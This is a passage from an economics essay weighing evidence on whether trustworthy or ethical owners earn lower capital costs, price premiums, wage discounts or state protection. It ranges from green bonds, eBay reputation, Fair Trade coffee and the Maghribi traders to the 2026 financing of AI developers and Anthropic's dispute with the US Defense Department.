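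Studies of broader ethical ratings report differences that fall between these extremes. *The Contributions of Betas versus Characteristics to the ESG Premium* (2019), summarized in Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022), found that companies rated one standard deviation lower had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6% a year. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2023) examined what managers told investors about their companies' cost of capital and found that, since 2016, managers of green companies had put it about one percentage point lower than managers of polluting companies did. Managers use this figure to decide what to build, so the difference matters even if they were wrong.

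All of these studies compare companies that investors can easily tell apart, for example by whether they make cigarettes. Investors couldn't identify a growth maximizer that sells ordinary software by its product, so it might pay no more for capital than other companies do.

### Bonds that differ only in their purpose

Cities sometimes sell green bonds and ordinary bonds on the same day. The money from a green bond has to go to something like clean water or public transport, while the money from an ordinary bond can go to anything. The city repays both out of the same revenue, so any difference in yield has to come from investors preferring one kind of bond to the other.

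In *Where's the Greenium?* (2020), Larcker and Watts compared 640 such pairs from US cities and other local governments, matched by issuer, date, maturity and credit rating. The bonds dated from June 2013 to July 2018 (Advisor Perspectives, *There Is No Green Premium in the Municipal Bond Market*, 2021). In about 85% of the pairs, the yields were identical. On average, the green bonds paid 0.45 basis points more, so the label did not lower borrowing costs.

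Investors have since accepted slightly lower yields on green bonds. *The Emerging Greenium* covers 1,027 pairs of green and conventional bonds from 2013 to 2022 and finds that after 2018 the green bonds paid 2.3 basis points less. *Dissecting Green Returns* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2022) found a gap of 4.6 basis points between green German government bonds and otherwise identical ones. On $100 million of debt, 2.3 basis points is worth $23,000 a year, while a one-percentage-point cost from human-centered values would be $1 million.

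### Trusted companies in a crisis

Evidence from green bonds excludes any benefit from lower risk, which may be larger. *Social Capital, Trust, and Firm Performance* (Lins, Servaes and Tamayo, 2017) looked for this benefit in the financial crisis of 2008–09, when people suddenly had reason to doubt companies in general. It used US companies' social responsibility ratings from before the crisis as a sign of how much trust they had built up, and compared their share returns during the worst months. Highly rated companies returned four to seven percentage points more than poorly rated ones. They were also more profitable, sold more per employee and raised more debt.

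If a crisis like that came once every 15 years, an advantage of four to seven points would average 0.3 to 0.5 points a year. This estimate is generous because it assumes the benefit would be as large every time.

Studies of the next big crash, at the start of the pandemic in early 2020, had mixed results. Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Does CSR Matter in Times of Crisis?*, found that responsibility ratings had no effect on US share returns. Demers and colleagues (2021) also found no effect once they allowed for other differences between companies, such as spending on research. But Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) found that companies with high environmental and social ratings held up better. One possible explanation is that the pandemic, unlike the banking crisis, gave people no new reason to suspect companies of cheating. Another is that the ratings, which often differ considerably between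 agencies, are a poor measure of trust.

### How expensive money changes conduct

More expensive capital for badly behaved owners seems to help their benign rivals, but it may also make the badly behaved owners behave worse. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, find that polluting ("brown") companies pollute more when their cost of capital rises, while clean ("green") ones hardly change when theirs falls.

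Hartzmark and Shue sorted companies into five groups by greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output. The dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much per unit as the cleanest. They then looked for changes in the cost of capital that were unrelated to a company's own environmental decisions. One test used the part of a company's share return that came from a change in its cost of capital rather than in its expected profits. Another compared companies close to financial distress with others in the same industry when business improved, since upturns cut borrowing costs most for distressed companies. A third used swings in investors' demand for dividends, since higher demand makes capital cheaper for companies that pay large ones. All three tests showed the same pattern.

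Their explanation is that clean production usually costs a lot at the start and pays off slowly. Martin Marietta, a building materials supplier, had cut its emissions per ton of cement from 0.84 to 0.77 in three years by investing in new equipment. If lenders raised its borrowing costs, it could go back to its older methods and earn cash sooner. Hartzmark and Shue calculate that the switch would add about a million tons of emissions a year. That is 30 times the yearly emissions of Travelers, an insurance company that investors consider very green but that has almost nothing left to cut.

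Honesty also takes time to pay off, and in Shapiro's model the price premium needed to keep a seller honest rises with the interest rate. So charging a maximizer more for capital helps its benign rivals by slowing its growth, but also gives it more reason to cheat the people it deals with.

Hartzmark and Shue do not claim that avoiding polluters does more harm than good. A large enough increase in the cost of capital would shrink a polluter enough to reduce its total emissions. Investors could also promise cheaper capital to companies that become cleaner. But Hartzmark and Shue found that investors mostly rewarded companies with tiny emissions for cutting them by a large percentage.

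### Governments that cannot easily refuse to pay

A state is also an owner that needs to borrow, and no court can easily force it to repay. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that limits on a ruler's power can make the state stronger for this reason. English kings had forced people to lend and then delayed repayment. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and could stop the crown from breaking its promises. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

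Schultz and Weingast's *The Democratic Advantage* (2003) applies the argument to long rivalries between states. Britain had a smaller population and economy than France, but it could borrow more, and more cheaply, through more than a century of wars. They see a similar advantage for the United States over the Soviet Union. If they are right, trustworthiness can decide contests between great powers, a much larger effect than any bond study suggests.

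Parliament cannot account for the whole drop in English interest rates from 14% to 3%. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British borrowing costs stayed high for decades after 1688 and moved mainly with wars. Interest rates were also falling in other countries.

Modern data give little support to the simplest form of this idea. Saiegh (2005), in *Do Countries Have a "Democratic Advantage"?*, found that among developing countries from the 1970s to the 1990s, democracies did not pay lower interest rates than other governments and were more likely to reschedule their debts. Archer, Biglaiser and DeRouen (2007) found that being a democracy made no clear difference to a developing country's credit rating.

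Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh (2012), in *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, replied that such comparisons leave out the governments that nobody will lend to. The paper found that democracies did have an advantage once those governments were counted, largely because democracies were more likely to be able to borrow at all. That fits the case of the distrusted publisher, who got no press.

But lenders to a state look for limits on its power to default rather than for kindness. Many lenders to the English crown, for example, had seats or allies in Parliament. A democracy that puts schools and pensions ahead of its debts may be a riskier borrower than a harsh government that always pays.

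### What investors paid for AI developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a natural place to look for a trust premium among AI companies. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 because they worried that it was not developing AI safely. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ in its *AI Safety Index*, the highest grade it gave any developer. OpenAI got a C and Elon Musk's xAI got a D.

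In its *Form S-1* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it has to balance their returns against the interests of other people its conduct affects. Its founders keep 50.1% of the ordinary votes. The Los Angeles Times complained in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders would have to trust the founders to do the right thing.

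Investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026, when the company raised about $107 billion at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That month OpenAI raised $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, after seeking up to $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

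Relative to revenue, the valuations don't look like a reward for the more cautious company. For 2025, the table uses the revenue figure Anthropic gave when it raised money that September, and the $1 billion a month OpenAI's finance chief reported shortly before its staff sold shares in October. For 2026, Anthropic's figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, and OpenAI's revenue comes from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which relies on an unnamed source.

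| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, autumn 2025 | $183 billion | $500 billion |
| Yearly revenue at the current pace | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 37 | 42 |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Yearly revenue at the current pace | $81 billion | $50 billion |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 19 | 25 |

Both times, investors paid somewhat less for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for a dollar of OpenAI's. That doesn't mean they dislike safety, since they may expect OpenAI to grow faster or to earn more from its hundreds of millions of users later. OpenAI also had much larger losses. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion.

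The debt market shows no clear reward for good conduct either. In a $35 billion deal to finance chips for Anthropic, the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed most of the loans. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reported that lenders charged 5.75% on the guaranteed part and 8.5% on about $4.4 billion of junior debt, whose repayment depended on Anthropic itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) reported that junior debt from Anthropic's financing deals was trading at yields above 10% by late November.

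xAI's owner borrowed more cheaply despite xAI's lower safety grade. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and in June it sold $25 billion of bonds at 5.35% to 6.65%. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt* (2026) gives the interest bill before and after. Musk's social network X and xAI had paid $1.8 billion a year on $17.5 billion of debt, or 10.3%, and SpaceX would pay $1.5 billion on $25 billion, or 6%. The merger cut the interest rate by more than four points without requiring xAI to become any safer. It only put a company with a better credit rating behind the debt.

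Borrowing costs also depend on when a company borrows. By October the most expensive part of a new $40 billion SpaceX loan cost up to 8.75%, which Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt*, attributes to investors' worries about AI. But average yields on US corporate bonds had also risen by about 1.2 percentage points during the year, according to Vossos, in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise*. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company and one of OpenAI's largest backers, paid as much as 9.75% on its dollar bonds, according to The Straits Times' *SoftBank raises $14.2 billion in world's biggest high-yield corporate bond sale* (2026).

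Lenders have given financial reasons for charging Anthropic so much. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* lists the company's uncertain profits, its roughly $900 billion of spending commitments and its dependence on one line of business. A reputation for safety could reduce Anthropic's interest payments if it ever persuaded rating agencies that the company was a better risk. The interest rate on its $15 billion credit line falls from 1.25 percentage points above a benchmark to 0.75 as its rating rises from BBB− to A, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). If Anthropic borrowed the full $15 billion, that difference would save it $75 million a year.

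This evidence cannot isolate the effect of trust, because there are only a few such companies and they differ in growth, losses, products, owners and when they raised money. The Paypers reported that investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion in November, after the company shared its finances and technology shares fell. Even a $100 billion trust premium would be undetectable amid swings that large. Some investors also back both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia had put about $30 billion into OpenAI and bought shares in Anthropic's private sale.

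Anthropic's S-1 filing contains hints that the company did not expect investors to pay more for its shares because of its scruples. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Goel, in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, notes that the company also warned that its public positions on safety could bring "political backlash". Its reputation for safety could therefore make it a riskier investment. However, lawyers write such filings to avoid lawsuits, and may have toned down any promise that a shareholder could later hold against the company.

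Sympathetic investors probably mattered more when Anthropic was starting out. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long worried about AI risk, led its first funding round of $124 million in 2021, when it had nothing to sell. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend this kind of direct funding. If other investors would have refused or offered much less, his support was worth more to the company than a small discount on its later borrowing.

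### Savings compared with a values cost of one point

The estimates differ by a factor of several hundred.

| Comparison | Saving for the better-behaved side, points a year |
|---|---|
| Green and ordinary city bonds, 2013–18 | none |
| Green and ordinary city bonds, after 2018 | 0.02 |
| Clean and dirty shares, in Berk and van Binsbergen's model | 0.004 to 0.08 |
| Trusted and distrusted companies, if 2008–09 recurs every 15 years | 0.3 to 0.5 |
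| Green and polluting companies, by their managers' own account | 1 |
| Companies with better and worse ethical ratings | 1.6 |
| Ordinary and "sin" companies | 2 to 3.5 |

The small figures come from comparisons in which the two sides differ almost only in their ethics. The large figures probably also reflect some differences in risk or luck, because they come from comparing different companies.

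Cheaper capital adds to an owner's growth only in proportion to the outside money it uses. A benign owner with one dollar of outside money for every dollar of its own needs a saving of one percentage point to cover a values cost of one point. If it saved only 2.3 basis points, as on recent green bonds, it would need $43 of outside money for every dollar of its own, which no lender would allow. If it saved 2.5 points, the sin-stock estimate without tobacco, it would need only 40 cents of outside money per dollar, but this saving applies only against rivals whose business investors openly shun. Even those rivals may escape part of the penalty, since Hartzmark and Shue cite research showing that polluting companies raise their total value by moving clean and dirty assets into separate firms.

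An owner that funds its growth from profits gains nothing from cheaper capital. If AI makes the largest owners rich enough to stop raising money, any advantage the benign ones get from being trusted will have to come from customers, workers and governments rather than investors.

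## Do customers, trading partners and workers reward good conduct?

An owner that funds its own growth still needs customers and suppliers, and for now it also needs workers. Customers, trading partners and workers seem to give up more for someone they trust than bond buyers do, often around a tenth of a price, a sale or a wage. But owners who want only growth can also earn much of this benefit, and the part that comes from workers will shrink if AI systems take over their jobs.

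### One postcard dealer under eight names

Sellers with good reputations also tend to write better descriptions, answer questions faster and stock better goods, so it is hard to tell how much the reputation itself is worth. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) removed these differences by having one person act as all the sellers. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards on eBay, an auction site where buyers can rate a seller after each sale. His account had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and sorted postcards into pairs of similar lots. He sold one randomly chosen lot from each pair under his established name and the other under a new one. He gave buyers the same packing and service from every account, but they had no way of knowing this.

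Across 198 pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.20 on a typical lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to nearly 19%. Some of the difference may come from old customers who remembered good service. Counted lot by lot, 24% of the established account's bidders had rated that account before the experiment, compared with 11% of the new accounts' bidders.

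If an owner's yearly sales equal its capital, charging 8% more could add eight percentage points a year to its growth, far more than it could save on a green bond. But Swanson was equally honest under all eight names. Buyers were paying for a long record, and a growth maximizer who had shipped 2,000 parcels without complaint would have had one too. Resnick and colleagues report that virtually all significant sellers on eBay had strong reputations, so the premium gave established sellers an advantage over newcomers but not over each other.

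Buyers were also slow to reward good ratings or punish bad ones. The new accounts earned about ten positive ratings each over the twelve weeks, but these had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. In a second experiment, the researchers bought postcards from three of the new accounts and left complaints that the items were worse than described. Swanson then listed 35 more pairs. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16. The complaints did not noticeably lower the price.

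The second experiment was small, but buyers seem to have ignored useful information. In an earlier set of eBay sales, fairly new sellers with one past complaint or neutral rating received another in 2.5% of their sales, compared with 0.7% for similar sellers with a clean record. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score on the listing page, which was positive ratings minus negative ones. Cabral and Hortacsu found that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003. A seller could therefore cheat occasionally and keep most of its premium until a small change to a web page made the cheating easier to see.

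### Paying more for a stranger's benefit

The postcard buyers wanted to protect themselves. An owner who spends money on outsiders needs customers who care about those outsiders.

The Fair Trade label on coffee certifies that small farmers in poor countries received a guaranteed minimum price and an extra payment, and that nobody used forced or child labor. In surveys, over 75% of US coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for coffee with the label. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested what shoppers actually do by running two experiments in 26 stores of a US grocery chain in 2008 and 2009.

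Both experiments used the same two coffees, which were Fair Trade. In the first, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins while the other half used a similar label with only the brand name. After four weeks the stores swapped labels. In the second, stores raised the price of both coffees by a dollar for four weeks and put up a sign saying the higher price supported Fair Trade.

| | More expensive coffee | Cheaper coffee |
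|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label on sales at the usual price | +8% | +13% |
| Price increase in the second experiment | $11.99 to $12.99 | $10.99 to $11.99 |
| Effect of the price increase on sales | +2% | −30% |

Buyers of the more expensive coffee appear to have accepted the increase, although the data are also consistent with a 13% fall in sales. Judging by earlier price changes, the same increase without the Fair Trade sign would have cut sales by about a third. Many buyers of the cheaper coffee seem to have switched to the only other coffee still selling for $10.99. Applying these effects to the stores' average sales suggests that the higher prices reduced the amount sold of the two coffees by 9% but left revenue from them about the same.

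We can use the first experiment to estimate how much generosity customers will pay for. Suppose an owner makes 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and a label raises sales by 10%. The owner can then spend 2.7 cents of each dollar on outsiders and make the same total profit as before. The extra payment to Fair Trade farmers was 20 cents a pound, or less than 2 cents per dollar of the shelf price, so the label could easily have paid for itself. To give away 10 cents of each dollar and keep the same total profit, the owner would need the label to raise sales by 50%.

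Customers may pay more when the seller gives more to charity. Elfenbein and McManus (2010), cited by Hainmueller and colleagues, found that eBay items sold for more when the seller promised part of the price to charity, and that the premium grew with the size of the donation. But to break even, the seller needs the premium to grow as fast as the donation.

Buyers also cannot tell, even after using a product, whether the farmer was paid fairly. Economists call such a quality a *credence* attribute. A company can therefore claim to pay farmers fairly without bearing the higher costs of a rival that actually does. An independent certifier can solve this problem by checking the claim.

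A Fair Trade certificate describes the coffee rather than the values of the company selling it. Walmart, McDonald's and Dunkin' Donuts all sold Fair Trade coffee. If a growth maximizer buys the same certified beans at the same price and gets the same increase in sales, the benign owner gains no advantage over it. The farmers still benefit, and a benign owner may care more about that than about its market share.

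### Trust between countries

Trading partners may also buy more from people they trust. In *Cultural Biases in Economic Exchange?*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008) studied this using surveys of about 1,000 people in each of up to 17 European populations, which measured how much respondents trusted people from various countries. In a separate survey, people who reported more trust also thought a stranger was more likely to return 1,000 euros sent by mistake.

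The comparison controls for each country's general reputation, distance, language and transport costs. It therefore measures the effect of, for example, the British trusting the French less than expected, given how much the British trust others and how much others trust the French. When the importing country's trust in the exporter was one standard deviation higher, exports were 10% higher. The effect was stronger for goods that vary a lot in quality, where a buyer has more to fear from a dishonest seller. Countries also invested more in those they trusted.

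Trade could have produced the trust, so Guiso and colleagues used only the part of trust that shared religion and similar physical appearance could predict, since recent trade cannot have caused either. The estimated effect of trust on trade rose from 10% to 63%. They caution that the larger figure would be too high if religion and ancestry also affect trade in other ways, such as legal and cultural ties, which they may.

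These results are weak evidence on whether good conduct pays. The method controls for each country's general reputation, so it excludes any trust a country has earned from everyone by keeping its word. The remaining differences in trust depended on things like religion, appearance and old wars. England and France were at war for 198 of the years between 1000 and 1970, which Guiso and colleagues think is enough to explain their unusually low trust in each other. A business owner could behave perfectly and still lose trade to a less honest rival who seemed more familiar.

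### Merchants who shared news of cheating

For owners who trade where courts are weak, a reputation among other traders could be worth much more than 10% of sales. The most famous example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily steal the proceeds or lie about the price. Many of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue's store of old documents, the geniza.

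Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued from these letters that the merchants had formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents and shared news of who had cheated. An agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the business of all. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, presented a game-theoretic model of how this worked.

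When merchants share news of thefts, they can deter an agent from stealing with less extra pay. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 100, and money earns 10% a year. As with the price premium for honest sellers, paying him more than he could earn elsewhere deters theft if losing the extra pay would cost him at least as much as he could steal. If no merchant will ever hire a thief, an extra 10 at the end of each year is enough, because 10 a year forever is worth 100 today. But if another merchant who has not heard about the theft hires him on the same terms a year later, he loses only one year's extra pay. That payment would have to be 110, and nobody would pay 110 a year to protect goods worth 100.

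Historians disagree about whether the Maghribi traders' coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, found that none of the examples offered as evidence showed a coalition at work. They argued that the merchants used the legal system to enforce their agreements. Greif had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, where he used a quantitative analysis of the surviving sources to argue that courts did not play a major role. He defended his account again in *The Maghribi traders* (2012), where he contrasted the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who relied more on courts and on the threat of ending a single relationship.

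The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the merchants belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements, and Greif, in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, accepts that courts and reputation both generally matter. Goldberg (2012), drawing on the merchants' letters, accounts and court testimony, also describes them using both gossip and the law. The case is therefore good evidence that reputation helped these merchants, but not that it could have replaced courts.

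Even on Greif's account, the system did not require good values, because an agent who cared only about money had the same reason to stay honest as one with a conscience. An honest merchant outside the group would have gained little from his honesty, because the members had no easy way to learn about it. A benign owner would profit from such a network only if he were inside it and growth maximizers stayed outside.

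### Workers who accept less pay

Workers can reward an employer by accepting lower wages, working harder or staying longer. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested the first of these in online marketplaces for short jobs. Workers who learned that an employer was socially responsible were willing to do the same job for less pay.

In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up their own firm to hire people. They varied both the wage and whether they advertised the work as socially oriented, and collected data on more than 1,100 job seekers. The social message increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% higher wage would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes.

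Once hired, employees can respond to a firm's good conduct by behaving worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2017), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the firm's charitable giving. The number who shirked or cheated was 24% higher when the firm gave to charity. They suggest that people felt the good deed entitled them to behave a little worse.

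Online jobs last hours or days, so they can't show whether people will accept lower pay for years. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu looked for longer-term evidence in Swedish records that link workers to their employers. They found that people earned about 9% to 10% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors, and that the gap was larger for highly skilled workers. Some of the gap may come from other differences between sectors, such as job security or hours. Employers in a sustainable sector such as wind power also may not care about the environment.

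A wage discount of 9% could still be worth more than any of the savings on capital. If a firm spends 50 cents a year on wages per dollar of capital, the discount saves it 4.5 cents, or 4.5 points of growth a year. That would more than cover a values cost of one point. But if AI systems take over nine-tenths of the work and wages fall to 5 cents, the same discount is worth only 0.45 points.

### Researchers who choose between AI companies

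AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom have strong opinions about the risks of AI. Good conduct should therefore be at least as likely to attract talent in AI as in any other industry.

Anthropic seems to have done well at attracting and keeping staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI.

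Some of those who moved gave safety as a reason. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic that month. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August, saying he wanted to focus on AI alignment, but left about six months later for a new company.

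The retention figures have other explanations. Anthropic was smaller than its rivals and hiring fast, and a company in that position will take more people from a large rival than it loses to them, even if nobody cares about its values. Its valuation was also rising fast, so staff who left early risked giving up part of the gain on their shares or options. Ambitious researchers may also want to work at whichever company they think is building the best models.

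Events at OpenAI in November 2023 show how hard it is to separate loyalty from money. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company, which had a duty to put humanity's interests ahead of profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them admired Altman or thought the board had handled the dismissal badly. But they were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that deal at risk.

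Better evidence comes from workers who were willing to give up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares away. In 2025, Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said many of his employees had turned Meta down and that he would not raise individual salaries to match its offers. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation may have saved it a lot of money. But Amodei had an obvious interest in saying this, and the employees may have expected their Anthropic shares to be worth more than Meta's offers.

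Researchers can also judge an employer better than most customers and investors can, because they see what it does in private. They attend the meetings where managers decide whether to delay a product, and they know whether a safety team got the computers it was promised. A growth maximizer that wants to attract them has to keep behaving well inside the company as well as outside, which makes good conduct harder to imitate.

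If AI systems come to do most of the research, a benign owner would lose most of its advantage in attracting talent, because its maximizing rival would need to attract fewer people with scarce skills. At about the same time, the rival would find it easier to pretend to be benign, because it would have fewer employees who could resign and tell others what they saw.

### What happens if people earn and spend less

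The extra sales from ethical labels depend on people having money to spend. Suppose an owner sells 70% of its output to people and the rest to other businesses, and only people care about its ethics. A label that raises sales to people by 10% raises total sales by 7%. At a profit of 30 cents per dollar of sales, the increase would pay for about 2 cents of generosity per dollar of original sales. If people's share of sales fell to 7%, the label would raise total sales by only 0.7% and pay for about 0.2 cents.

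People who lose their wages may still have money from shares, pensions or public payments. Benign owners could also give them money, which would preserve a market for ethical products. But growth maximizers could sell to the same people without having helped to support them.

A reputation for reliability depends less on human spending. A business that buys parts from a stranger loses money if the parts fail, even if an AI agent places the order and no person sees them. So the kind of trust the postcard dealer had could keep its value after most human customers and workers have gone, but a growth maximizer can also earn it just by delivering what it sells.

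## Do states and allies protect owners they see as legitimate?

An owner that needs few workers and few human customers still operates on a state's territory. The government can refuse it land and electricity, cancel its contracts, break it up or seize it. If the owner is a state, other states can unite against it. *Legitimacy* is others' acceptance that an actor may hold the power it has, and an owner seen as legitimate should face these dangers less often.

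Avoiding a rare disaster can be worth more than a steady saving. Suppose an owner without protection has a 2% chance each year of losing half of what it owns, an average loss of one percentage point a year. If legitimacy removes that danger, the owner gains a trust premium of one point, over 40 times what issuers save on recent green bonds.

### What acceptance is worth to a firm

A gold mining firm's value can depend heavily on acceptance, because its mines cannot move away from officials who issue permits or neighbors who can block the road. *Spinning Gold* (Henisz, Dorobantu and Nartey, 2014) studied 26 mines owned by 19 listed companies and used more than 50,000 events in news reports to measure whether politicians, local communities and others were cooperating with each mine or fighting it. Investors valued the companies at 72% less than the estimated value of the gold they controlled.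 Accounting for conflict and cooperation reduced the unexplained discount to between 13% and 37%. Part of this effect may come from mines that were both unpopular and badly run, but it is still far larger than any effect in the bond market.

Acceptance doesn't require good conduct, though. A growth maximizer can get state protection by paying a politician to sit on its board. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) compared 450 companies that had a politician, or a politician's close associate, among their directors or large shareholders with similar companies that did not. Governments rescued 11.3% of the connected companies and 4.4% of the others.

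A good image can also reduce a company's punishment for misconduct. *Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015) found that, among US companies caught bribing foreign officials, prosecutors accepted smaller fines from those with better social responsibility ratings.

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes support people give an organization because it serves their interests from support they give because they think it does the right thing. A benign owner can expect an advantage only from the second kind, since a maximizer can serve people's interests just as well. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows what can happen when an owner becomes less useful to the state by doing what it thinks is right.

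### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Under Anthropic's terms, also described in the order, the Department could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI rather than a person decides whom to attack.

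That autumn the Department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that his concerns were understandable, though other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk to national security, a label Congress created to guard against sabotage by foreign enemies. Or he might treat the company as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct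 private production, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The punishment could have cost Anthropic far more than the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of the company's annual revenue when it raised money in September 2025. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by at least half, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

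Customers reacted quickly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with an Anthropic contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

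### Two courts and two meanings of trust

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left the Department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. In the accompanying opinion, quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026), she wrote that the Department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

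On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing them in public. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect, and was arguing only that it could not trust Anthropic.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one, under a different law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law Lin considered covers sabotage by an "adversary", while this one covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. It also concluded that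 the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for speaking out.

The two judges in the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. If that reading stands, a benign owner who refuses to allow a military use gets no more protection from this law than an owner who refuses for a selfish reason.

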